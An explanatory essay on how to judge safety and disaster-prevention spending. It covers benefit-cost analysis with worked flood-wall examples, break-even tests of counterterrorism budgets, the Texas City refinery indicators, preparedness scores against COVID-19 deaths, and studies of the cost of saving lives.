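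The remaining remedy is to pool results from many places or years so that good and bad luck partly cancel. Thirty years without a flood in one town prove little about its embankment, but a hundred towns would normally have enough floods between them to show whether embankments work on average, though not whether any particular one does. Pooling helps much less if a single storm can flood all the towns.

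Mitchell and colleagues warn that one or two great disasters could overwhelm even a global trend in disaster deaths, and they name 2004, 2008 and 2010 as years of very high mortality. The last two are in the 2005–2014 baseline for the Sendai death rate, so some of the 65 percent fall in that rate may be due to bad luck in the first decade rather than better protection in the second.

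## The case for estimating risk reduction in advance

Pooling results from many towns works only after those towns have built their defences and waited for floods. A council deciding whether to build a wall this year needs an answer sooner, because people may drown if it waits for the next flood. Some people therefore judge safety spending by estimating in advance how much it will lower expected losses.

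Even when a disaster does happen, a single event is a poor basis for judging safety spending. *Mitigation Saves* (2020), from the National Institute of Building Sciences, gives the example of a brewery in Van Nuys, California. Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening it just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion, or more than $180 for each dollar spent. If the earthquake had struck another part of the state, the same work would have saved nothing that day. An owner deciding whether to strengthen another brewery needs an average over all the earthquakes that might happen, which neither result provides.

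An estimate can also draw on far more evidence than a town's own record of disasters. The town may have flooded only once in living memory, but its river gauge has recorded the water level every day, a surveyor can measure how high each house stands, and floods elsewhere have shown how much damage a metre of water does to a house.

### From flood sizes to a verdict

The usual method is benefit-cost analysis, which expresses a project's benefits and costs in money and divides the benefits by the costs. According to RAND, an American research organisation, projects seeking FEMA's hazard mitigation grants need a ratio of at least 1, and applicants complain that the analysis is cumbersome. FEMA calculates the ratio from the project's benefits, its costs, the hazard risk, and economic factors such as the project's useful life.

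Suppose a town is considering a flood wall. The analyst starts with the hazard, meaning the yearly chance of floods of different sizes. For each size, she estimates the exposure (the value of the property the water would reach) and the vulnerability (the share of that value it would destroy). Multiplying exposure by vulnerability gives the loss. She then recalculates the losses with the wall in place.

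| Flood | Yearly chance | Property reached | Share destroyed | Loss without the wall | Loss with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | $50 million | 10% | $5 million | $0 |
| Medium | 2% | $200 million | 20% | $40 million | $10 million |
| Large | 0.5% | $500 million | 40% | $200 million | $200 million |

Without the wall, the expected annual loss is $0.5 million from small floods, $0.8 million from medium ones and $1 million from large ones, a total of $2.3 million. The wall reduces this to $1.2 million, avoiding an average of $1.1 million in losses a year. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the large flood, which goes over the wall. A full analysis would replace the three sizes with a continuous curve of losses and probabilities but would use the same arithmetic.

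Analysts can easily leave out the probabilities. An analyst who assumed the medium flood would happen every year, and so credited the wall with saving $30 million annually, would overstate that part of the benefit by a factor of fifty. The economist Reinhard Mechler, who reviewed the field in 2016, warns against this mistake and mentions published benefit-cost ratios of 100 to 1 and even 1,000 to 1.

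The last step is to discount the savings, because the wall costs $20 million now and the savings are spread over the 50 years it will stand. Money saved later is worth less than money today, partly because the council could have put the $20 million to other uses. At a discount rate of r, a dollar saved in year t is worth 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ today. The $1.1 million saved in year 30 is worth about $440,000 today at a rate of 3.1 percent but only about $145,000 at 7 percent.

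| Discount rate | Value today of 50 years of savings | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $55.0 million | 2.75 |
| 2.2% | $33.2 million | 1.66 |
| 3.1% | $27.8 million | 1.39 |
| 5% | $20.1 million | 1.00 |
| 7% | $15.2 million | 0.76 |

The wall's benefits exceed its costs at a discount rate of 3.1 percent but not at 7 percent, and FEMA has recently used both. ASFPM's *Benefit-Cost Analysis (BCA)*, a news page from the American association of floodplain managers, reports that the agency cut its rate from 7 to 3.1 percent in May 2024 and that the rate was back at 7 percent by July 2025, after action by the White House budget office. FEMA's *Update to the Discount Rate Used in Benefit-Cost Analysis of Mitigation Projects* (2024) told applicants that the cut might allow some projects to reach a benefit-cost ratio of 1. The invented wall would have passed in the summer of 2024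 and failed a year later, even though the flood risk was the same.

The choice of discount rate depends partly on how much weight today's taxpayers should give to people living in the town decades from now, so evidence about floods can't settle which rate is right. The National Institute of Building Sciences lists among its open questions whether the 7 percent rate makes "economic and ethical sense".

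### About four dollars, or six

Mechler found 39 studies of disaster risk reduction containing 52 analyses. He excluded the 13 analyses that did not account for probability. In the rest, benefits averaged 3.7 times costs, which he rounded to about four. The average was 4.6 for floods, 3.0 for earthquakes, 2.6 for wind, and about 2 or lower for droughts, landslides and avalanches.

He rightly calls the evidence limited. Most of it came from flood studies, and individual estimates ranged from close to 0 to 50. The average is unweighted, so a study of one village counts as much as a study of a whole country. The projects were also not a random sample. Agencies sometimes commission these analyses to make the case for prevention, and they may be more willing to study projects that they expect to look good. Most of the analyses dealt with structures such as embankments, whose benefits are easier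 to price than those of training or community organisation. The average is decent evidence that prevention often pays, but it is little help in judging a particular project.

The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) takes a more uniform approach for the United States. It covers 23 years of grants from three federal agencies, which paid to buy out flood-prone houses, fit storm shutters, build safe rooms and strengthen buildings against earthquakes. It models future losses with and without this work and discounts the difference at 2.2 percent. The estimated benefit is $157.9 billion for a cost of $27.4 billion, or about $6 for each dollar spent. The estimated return is 7 to 1 for flood grants, 5 to 1 for wind grants, and 3 to 1 for earthquake and wildfire grants. These are forecasts, and most of the disasters concerned have not happened yet.

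Much of the estimated benefit comes from the dollar values assigned to avoided injuries and deaths. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) attributes $68.1 billion of the total, or 43 percent, to preventing roughly 600 deaths, a million injuries and 4,000 cases of post-traumatic stress disorder. At the $11.6 million per death that FEMA uses, 600 deaths come to about $7 billion, so injuries must account for most of the rest. For wind grants, the share is 89 percent. Without it, the $13.6 billion spent on wind protection would save only about $8 billion, and the ratio of savings to spending would fall from 5 to about 0.6. The wind grants may still have been justified, since safe rooms are built to protect people, but a reader who doesn't accept the dollar values shouldn't rely on the ratio.

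The researchers left out harms they could not price, including lost heirlooms, broken friendships, dead pets and damaged ecosystems. But they counted more than the institute's 2005 study, which covered only FEMA grants and found savings of $4 per dollar. They assumed that buildings last 75 years rather than 50 and added the costs of post-traumatic stress, insurance administration, and search and rescue. Some of the rise from $4 to $6 may therefore come from these accounting changes rather than from better projects.

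The institute complains that people have used the old figure of 4 to 1 to justify every kind of mitigation. IFRC's *Cost–benefit analysis of community-based disaster risk reduction* (2010), from the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, also found practitioners misquoting it, sometimes as 7 to 1. IFRC's own case studies show why no single ratio fits every project. In the Philippines, a footbridge that let villagers reach markets and schools during floods returned 24 to 1, while a dyke returned 0.7 to 1. These figures were incomplete because IFRC's principles rule out putting a monetary value on lives saved.

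### How far the risk would have to fall

Sometimes nobody can estimate a probability with any confidence. An analyst can then run the calculation backwards and ask how much good a programme would have to do to be worth its cost. Let C be its yearly cost, L the loss from the event, and p₀ and p₁ the event's yearly probability without and with the programme. The programme breaks even when

(p₀ − p₁) × L = C, or p₀ − p₁ = C ÷ L.

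To be worthwhile, a programme that spends $3 million a year against a $500 million flood must lower the yearly chance of the flood by at least 0.6 percentage points, so the flood town's reduction from 2 percent to 1 percent is enough. The formula gives this minimum without using the starting probability. But if the chance of the flood was only 0.5 percent to begin with, no programme at that price could be worthwhile, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by less than 0.6 points.

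Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied this test to American homeland security. They estimated that domestic counterterrorism spending had risen by about $75 billion a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, excluding roughly $50 billion in costs such as time spent in airport queues. They assumed, generously in their view, that older measures and a more watchful public already reduced the risk by 45 percent and that the new money reduced it by another 50 percentage points. The table shows how many attacks a year there would have to be without any security measures for the extra $75 billion to break even.

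| Size of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London transport, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases since 2001 in which Islamist terrorists had planned or carried out violence in the United States. The attackers killed 19 people in twelve years. Even if security agencies had stopped many worse plots, it is hard to believe that they prevented 300 Boston-sized attacks a year, so Mueller and Stewart concluded that the extra spending was probably too high.

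Some of this spending may pass the test. The FBI's counterterrorism budget was about $3 billion. If it reduced the risk by 90 percent, it would pay for itself by preventing one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years, which some readers will find plausible. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart thought they added almost nothing to the protection already in place.

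Defenders of the spending can say that agencies foil plots they never disclose. Mueller and Stewart answer that police usually publicise their successes, and that a *Washington Post* reporter who asked officials for examples, even in general terms, received none. Security may also deter people before they form a plot. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined attacker can always find an unguarded target, and that there were few plots even in the months before the new measures took effect. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because deterrence leaves little evidence.

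Another reply is that the estimated loss from each attack is too low. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the normal rate. Even if the entire loss from each attack were doubled, security spending would still have to prevent 150 Boston-sized attacks a year to be justified. An objection based on the wars that followed the 2001 attacks is harder to dismiss. If security spending could prevent an attack that would lead to another such war, the loss avoided would be far greater than $200 billion. Mueller and Stewart accept this reasoning but point out that the United States paid for the security and fought the wars as well.

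The conclusion is most open to challenge in the last row of the table. Someone who believes that without the spending terrorists would destroy part of New York with a nuclear weapon every few decades, and that the spending halves that risk, can justify all $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart consider such an attack very unlikely. The break-even test can't settle that disagreement, but it shows how likely the attack would have to be to justify the spending.

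A later Cato Institute calculation expressed the same idea in lives. To break even, the $978.5 billion spent on homeland security from 2002 to 2017 would have had to save 65,233 lives, or one for every $15 million. That number of lives is more than twenty times the death toll of 11 September.

### Asking forecasters

When engineers have no good model, a funder can ask people to forecast the harm with and without the programme. The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of the risk reduction. For example, one forecaster might put the chance of a serious flood in the next ten years at 20 percent without a flood wall and 8 percent with one, while another might agree on the 20 percent but think the wall would reduce it only to 18 percent.

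The funder can never check both of a forecaster's answers, but it can score forecasters on related questions that it can check, such as whether the river will pass four metres this winter or how many of the region's flood walls will fail inspection. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The funder can then give more weight to the forecasters with better records.

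Good scores on ordinary questions are weaker evidence of skill on questions about rare events. If an event has a 1 percent chance, a forecaster who says 2 percent will score on average only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1 percent, even though her estimate is twice the true risk. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after around 1,600 independent questions of this kind. This matters most for hazards with no record of past losses, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, where forecasters have no similar cases to practise on.

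The wording of the question matters too. Councils tend to build walls where engineers have found new danger, so a forecaster who hears that a wall was built may reasonably raise her estimate of the underlying flood risk. Comparing her estimates with and without the wall will then understate its benefit. Asking her to assume that the council chose at random whether to build removes this problem.

### When the inputs decide the answer

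The main objection to all these methods is that the analyst's choice of inputs determines the result. Mechler describes two studies of protecting homes from wind on the Caribbean island of St Lucia. One covered the whole island and found benefits of at most 25 cents per dollar spent, while the other covered typical houses at particular sites and found benefits of up to $2.70. In Istanbul, bracing an apartment block against earthquakes was not worth its cost until the researchers counted deaths, at $400,000 each, and looked more than ten years ahead. Analysts may also know in advance which answer their colleagues want. Mechler cites an internal World Bank review which found that staff often seemed to run the analysis only after making the key decisions.

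Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different inputs to show which of them matter. For the invented wall, suppose hydrologists can say only that the yearly chance of a medium flood is between 1 and 3 percent. At a discount rate of 3.1 percent, the ratio runs from 1.01 to 1.77, so the wall passes across the whole range. At 7 percent, the ratio runs from 0.55 to 0.97, so the wall fails across the whole range. The council could therefore skip further river studies and debate the discount rate instead. Varying one input at a time can still mislead if several are wrong in the same direction, and sensitivity analysis cannot reveal a cost that the analyst left out.

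Outside reviewers may notice what an estimator missed. Mueller and Stewart recount that in 2010 a National Research Council committee examined the Department of Homeland Security's methods of risk analysis. The committee called the methods for natural hazards "near state of the art" and noted that they had been tested against data, but it found no method for terrorism that was yet good enough to support decisions. Someone who distrusted all risk models would have missed that difference.

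Review helps less when the reviewers have a stake in the result. The page for the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) lists among its funders FEMA, whose grants the study assessed, and the International Code Council, which writes the building codes that the study estimated save $11 per dollar. Staff from both organisations also reviewed the parts that concerned their own organisation. The institute describes the sponsors' input as "merely informative" and appointed oversight committees that included university economists. These committees are better than no outside check, but a review by people with no connection to the grants or the codes would be more credible.

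The last remedy is to compare the estimate with what happens later. After even one flood, analysts can check whether a metre of water destroys a fifth of a house's value, as the estimate assumed, and correct that figure for every other town.

Mechler reports one such comparison, by Kull and colleagues, for embankments that had stood along the Rohini river in northern India since the 1970s. Using the official costs and the engineers' assumptions, they calculated a benefit-cost ratio of about 4.6. Including the actual cost of the land roughly halved it. Allowing for poor maintenance, which had led to embankment failures, reduced it to about 1.6. Counting the harm the embankments caused, such as waterlogged fields, brought it down to about 1. The original calculation had assumed that the embankments would hold, but an inspection could have revealed the poor maintenance before they failed.

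## The case for checking safeguards and preparedness

Some people would judge safety spending mainly by inspections like the one that could have saved the Rohini embankments. They prefer leading indicators, which measure safeguards against harm. One example is the share of alarms that pass a test. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries or fires.

Safeguards often fail well before the accident they were meant to prevent, so a test can reveal the problem while there is still time to fix it.

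Testing also produces evidence much faster than waiting for accidents. Suppose a chemical tank starts to overfill about once a year, and two independent alarms guard against a spill. If each alarm fails 10 percent of the time, both fail 1 percent of the time, and the plant can expect a spill about once a century. If maintenance slips until each alarm fails 30 percent of the time, both fail 9 percent of the time, and the plant can expect a spill about once every 11 years. The risk is nine times higher, yet the plant still has a 39 percent chance of going ten years without a spill. A technician could test 40 such alarms in a week, and would expect 4 failures before the decline and 12 after it.

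Multiplying the two alarms' failure probabilities works only if the alarms fail independently. When the same neglected maintenance programme covers both, they tend to fail together, and the risk is higher than calculated.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a 113-foot stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosions and fires killed 15 contractors working in and around nearby trailers and injured another 180 people.

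Five instruments did not work properly that day. The faults listed are the ones CSB thought most likely.

| Instrument | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tower level gauge | Calibrated for the wrong liquid density | Showed the level falling while the tower overfilled |
| Tower high-level alarm | Worn, misaligned parts | Did not sound |
| Tower sight glass | Dirty on the inside | Operators could not see the level |
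| Overflow drum alarm | Damaged float | Did not sound |
| Pressure vent valve | Sticking stem or air-supply fault | Failed a test, but the startup went ahead |

The last two faults did not cause the overfilling, though a working drum alarm might have given people time to leave. Staff had already reported problems with the level gauge, the sight glass and the vent valve. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and operators had not reported it.

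Spending figures would have given little warning. The refinery's maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003–2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The injury rate was misleading, as the site's managers told BP's head of refining in July 2004 that it was their "best ever".

Measures closer to the hazard were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the completion rate for follow-up actions on major hazards fell from 95 to 79 percent, against a target of 90. The manager responsible said the rate had fallen since BP dropped the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. Eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

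### What the injury rate measured

On the CSB's recommendation, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former U.S. Secretary of State, to review its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, distinguished between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. A refinery can improve personal safety with handrails and gloves even as its pipes corrode and its process safety gets worse.

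The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence that its process safety was acceptable. According to the CSB, senior executives considered intervening at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Injury rates are statistically weak evidence about rare disasters and, more fundamentally, they measured a different hazard.

The panel recommended using leading and lagging indicators together. Its examples of leading indicators included the share of equipment overdue for inspection. It conceded that such indicators are "not absolutely predictive", because equipment can fail even when its inspections are up to date.

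A second weakness is that people can complete the paperwork for a check without doing the check. CSB found that Texas City staff had ticked off startup steps they had not carried out and had marked an outdated procedure as current. Even when people do carry out a test, it can miss an important fault. Technicians usually tested the drum alarm by pushing its float up with a rod, which showed that the alarm would sound if the float rose but did not reveal the damage that probably stopped the float from working in liquid.

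### The indicators adopted afterwards

In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published *Recommended Practice 754*, a standard set of indicators in four tiers. Tier 1 counts the more serious leaks and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Both use common definitions and are suitable for public reporting. Tiers 3 and 4 cover earlier signs of trouble, and API leaves each company to define them for its own use. Outsiders can therefore compare companies mainly on the lagging indicators in Tiers 1 and 2, because companies usually don't publish the leading indicators in Tiers 3 and 4. This limits how far the public can rely on safeguard checks, however useful they are to managers.

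The drafting committee was also narrow. Its three union members withdrew in August 2009. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the CSB accepted the standard but regretted the absence of regulators, environmental groups and community leaders.

BP's board developed indicators that include overdue inspections and tests as well as leaks and fires, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. CSB presents these changes as progress but gives no accident rates to show whether refineries that use the indicators are safer.

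### Scoring countries before an epidemic

Pandemics are also too rare for governments to learn from their own record, so health officials score preparedness instead. In the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a country first assesses itself, and then outside experts visit and score capacities such as laboratories and disease surveillance from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Its researchers rely on public information, so they can cover countries that would not invite an inspection, but it is harder for them to tell whether a capacity exists in practice.

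The 7-1-7 target measures how quickly a country deals with actual outbreaks. The country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete the first steps of its response within 7 days of notification. Suppose cholera appears in a district on 1 May. A nurse recognises it on 6 May but cannot reach the health ministry until 9 May, and the ministry has the first measures in place by 14 May. Detection and response each met the target at 5 days, but notification took 3 days instead of 1, so the ministry knows that it needs to fix its reporting system.

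Small outbreaks are common, so a ministry can collect many such records while it waits for a pandemic. The times are lagging indicators for the outbreaks they measure but leading indicators for a larger one, as the leaks at Texas City were for the explosion. The main gap is undetected outbreaks, which never enter the record, so a country with very poor surveillance could still report good times.

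A written plan is weaker evidence than either an outbreak or a live exercise. Suppose a ministry promises in its plan that an officer will answer the outbreak line at any hour and that the laboratory will return results within a day. An assessor reading the plan could give full marks for both. If she runs an exercise, ringing the line at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and sending the laboratory a dummy sample, she may find that the number belongs to someone who retired last year and that the laboratory has run out of chemicals. An unannounced exercise is better evidence than an announced one, because staff can prepare if they know the date, but it still tests only what the organisers thought to include.

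### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The 2019 Index ranked the United States first, yet the United States later reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. That is only one case, but early comparisons of many countries were also discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both scores with reported deaths per million up to July 2020. The two scores agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Their correlations with deaths were weaker, at 0.31 and 0.37, and in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

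Reported deaths are a poor test because counting deaths accurately is part of being prepared. Suppose COVID-19 kills 1,000 people per million in a country that records 90 percent of these deaths, and 1,500 per million in a country that records 30 percent. The official figures will be 900 and 450 per million, so the country that protected its people better will appear to have twice the death rate.

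COVID-19 deaths were under-reported on this scale. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* cites an estimate that global deaths were at least three times the reported number, and links better preparedness to more complete data. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* examined first-wave deaths missing from official counts and found that the Index's detection score was more consistently related to them than any of its other components.

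Instead of official COVID-19 counts, researchers can use excess mortality, which is deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the pandemic. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* estimated this for 191 countries and territories, but only 74 had suitable weekly or monthly death records. Most of the other figures came from a statistical model. If the model predicts deaths partly from features that well-prepared countries share, such as good health care, its estimates may already contain some of the link between preparedness and deaths that researchers then find.

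Age matters too, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Suppose an infection kills 5 percent of the people over 65 who catch it and 0.1 percent of everyone else who does. If everyone is equally likely to catch it, a country where 20 percent of people are over 65 will have about 3.6 times as many deaths per person as one where 4 percent are. In a comparison of crude death rates, the older country's health system would look worse just because its population is older.

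The cut-off date for counting deaths can reverse the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared Index scores with COVID-19 death rates in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with fewer deaths. Preparedness may have helped more once governments had to run vaccination campaigns, or the early figures may mostly reflect where the virus arrived first.

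A 2022 analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, which is harder to dismiss, found little relation between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. But Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, compared each country's excess deaths with the number expected from its age structure, and found that countries with higher Index scores did better on this measure.

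Differences in age and under-reporting help explain why the earliest studies went wrong, but they don't fully explain this disagreement. The *Lancet* study also used estimated infections and deaths rather than official counts, and it adjusted for age when comparing fatality rates. But it analysed infections and fatality separately, and adjusted both for national income. Rich countries usually have higher preparedness scores. If a country is well prepared because it could afford laboratories and nurses, adjusting for income removes part of the benefit of preparedness. Without the adjustment, other benefits of wealth may be mistaken for benefits of preparedness. The better choice depends on how much of wealth's protection comes through preparedness, which nobody has measured well.

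Judging by the later work, the scores probably contain some information about how well countries protect their people, but they still poorly predict how any one country will do. The United States ranked first because it had the laboratories and specialists, but the Index could not measure how well its leaders would use them or whether the public would follow their advice.

### Programmes that count participants

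Researchers have compared countries' preparedness scores with deaths, but programmes that train officials to manage disasters rarely attempt anything similar. In *Monitoring and evaluating disaster risk management capacity*, Scott, Wooster and colleagues (2016) studied such programmes in Ethiopia, Haiti, Mozambique, Myanmar, Pakistan and the Philippines. Of the 13 they examined in depth, nine monitored only activities and outputs, three monitored outputs and outcomes, and one focused on outcomes.

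A typical indicator was the number of people at a workshop. The programmes did not measure how far participants could use what they had learned, so their figures were even weaker evidence than a written plan. Four programmes did internal evaluations, but none had an independent one. Programmes in general may do worse, because Scott and colleagues deliberately favoured those that seemed likely to be good examples. Staff mostly saw monitoring as an obligation to donors, and some said they did it only when a donor required it.

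The exception was a German-funded programme in Mozambique. The two governments agreed on the outcomes they wanted, and managers could then change the activities as they saw fit. Staff had a week of training in the monitoring system at the start and were still using it three years after the programme ended. Scott and colleagues caution that Mozambique already had strong political support for disaster management and a good relationship with its donor, so the same approach might not work elsewhere.

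## Does more spending go with less harm?

Evidence from life-saving programmes, disaster budgets and national health systems suggests that more spending goes with less harm, but only loosely, largely because a dollar buys far more protection in some uses than in others. A council therefore probably can't judge its safety from its budget alone, and still needs control groups, risk models or pump tests.

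### The price of a year of life

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States, from vaccines and fire safety to limits on benzene. They adjusted the estimates where they could to make them comparable, and divided the net cost of each measure by the years of life it would save.

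| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Spending $1 million on the median medical measure buys about 53 years of life, while spending it on the median measure to control toxic substances buys about four months. At the extremes, some measures saved more money than they cost, while limiting chloroform from paper mills would have cost $99 billion for each year of life saved.

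In a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, an American think tank, Tengs found no relationship between how cost-effective a life-saving measure was and how widely it was used. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per year of life saved, but only 80 percent of black newborns were screened. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, and by her account they were fully in place.

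Tengs also took ten measures on which the country was spending about $210 million a year and calculated what the same money would buy under other rules for choosing among them.

| How to spend the $210 million | Years of life saved per year |
|---|---|
| As in practice | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most years of life first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| Measures that reach the most people first | 8,999 |
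| Lowest cost per year of life first | 9,325 |

The last rule was certain to do best because it selects for the quantity shown in the table. But with the same budget in every row, the best result is still 22 percent higher than the worst.

### The 60,000 lives

In 1996 Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, repeated the exercise with 185 measures. Together these cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.23 million years of life, a difference of about 60,000 lives a year.

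The law professor Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found serious problems with the regulatory data. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of them into effect. But Tengs told a Senate committee that the study had assumed zero use for only 20 of the 185, so it must have counted at least 59 rules that the EPA never put into effect as at least partly in force. Nobody could move money to a better use if it was not being spent on these rules. The chloroform control, at $99 billion per year of life saved, had never been proposed.

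Tengs answered that some companies might have been taking these precautions without a rule, according to the experts she consulted. Heinzerling thought this implausible, since a company has little reason to spend millions on protection that mostly benefits other people. Heinzerling's argument is stronger, particularly because Tengs and Graham did not publish which measures they had counted as in use.

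She also found duplicates. The 1996 study listed the phosphorus-plant controls five times, and the 1995 study included two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass plants that differed by a factor of more than 20. Both studies left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and both favoured measures that save young people soon. At the 5 percent discount rate that Tengs and Graham used, a year of life gained 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year, which greatly reduces the measured benefit of preventing cancers that take decades to develop.

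The 60,000 figure is therefore probably too high, but the published data don't show by how much. All the government regulations in the study, environmental or not, accounted for only $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion, so most of the money was outside the part that Heinzerling criticised. However, the spending that never happened was on some of the least cost-effective measures, which a reallocation would cut first.

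Graham described the lost lives as "statistical murder", and others cited the figure as the death toll of government regulation. The study doesn't support that reading, because over half of the potential gain was in medicine. Tengs herself protested that the papers were "simply not focussed on the EPA".

The cost of saving a year of life varies widely even without the disputed rules. In medicine alone, it was $158,000 for heart transplants, about 670 times the cost for sickle cell screening.

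### Disaster budgets that grew in the wrong place

Total disaster spending can rise while the part that prevents harm shrinks, as happened in the United States. In the three years before the 1988 presidential election, the federal government spent $5.00 per person on disaster relief and $1.41 on preparing for natural disasters. In the three years before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 per person on relief and 53 cents on preparedness, not counting firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

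These figures come from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), a study of voting, disaster damage and federal spending in American counties over five presidential elections. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at different elections and controlled for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. They therefore avoided directly comparing a county on a hurricane coast with one in a part of the Midwest that has few disasters.

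They found that relief spending had no significant effect on later damage, whereas a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before each of the last three elections they studied, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. One percent of preparedness spending over the previous two cycles was about $6.7 million, which works out to $7.37 of damage avoided for each dollar spent.

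A levee keeps working after the next election, so Healy and Malhotra also counted the savings in later election cycles. They assumed 4 percent interest and 6 percent yearly wear, which makes each cycle's saving worth about two-thirds of the one before. The total saving is about $15 per dollar spent.

When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Almost all preparedness money goes to shared protection such as flood control, which may partly explain why it had no detectable effect. A president who wants to be re-elected therefore has more reason to send cheques after a flood than to prevent one. According to WashU (2021), preparedness received 3 percent of federal disaster spending from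 1985 to 2010.

The $15 estimate is less certain than the finding that preparedness helps. The standard error of the damage estimate alone implies a 95 percent range of roughly $3 to $27. Counties also tend to receive preparedness money after a bad disaster, when damage would usually fall anyway. Adding controls for earlier damage and relief reduced the estimated effect by about a fifth, and other differences between counties may remain. The damage figures cover only property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit.

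The figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund. If officials funded the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would prevent less damage than the average dollar did. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge this and do not claim to know the best balance between preparedness and relief.

Voters may also be less short-sighted than the election results suggest. WashU describes research that attributes opposition to preparedness mainly to a lack of information about its advantages. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. These findings need not conflict with the county data, because people can approve of preparedness when asked and still not notice it when they vote.

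### Health budgets and child deaths

Relief spending rises because a disaster has happened, so counties with more damage tend to receive more relief. Relief clearly doesn't cause hurricanes, but the same pattern is harder to spot in health spending.

In *The impact of public spending on health*, Filmer and Pritchett (1999) compared child mortality across countries. Beyond the effects of factors such as income and education, public health spending explained less than one-seventh of 1 percent of the differences. They estimated that a developing country at the average income level spent $50,000 to $100,000 of public money per child death averted. GiveWell's much more recent estimates for its main programmes are between $3,500 and $5,500 per life saved.

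Some of that gap may be waste, or money for city hospitals that poor families never reach. Some of it comes from measuring only child mortality, since a health budget also pays to set broken bones and treat old people. But the relationship could be weak even if all the spending were effective. In an invented example with four equally populous districts, the health ministry sends the most money to the districts with the most disease, and each $1 million averts 20 deaths.

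| District | Deaths without spending | Spending | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $1 million | 20 |
| B | 60 | $2 million | 20 |
| C | 80 | $3 million | 20 |
| D | 100 | $4 million | 20 |

The money averts 200 deaths, but an analyst who saw only the last two columns would find no relationship between spending and deaths. If each $1 million averted only 10 deaths, the districts would have 30, 40, 50 and 60 deaths, and spending would appear to increase deaths.

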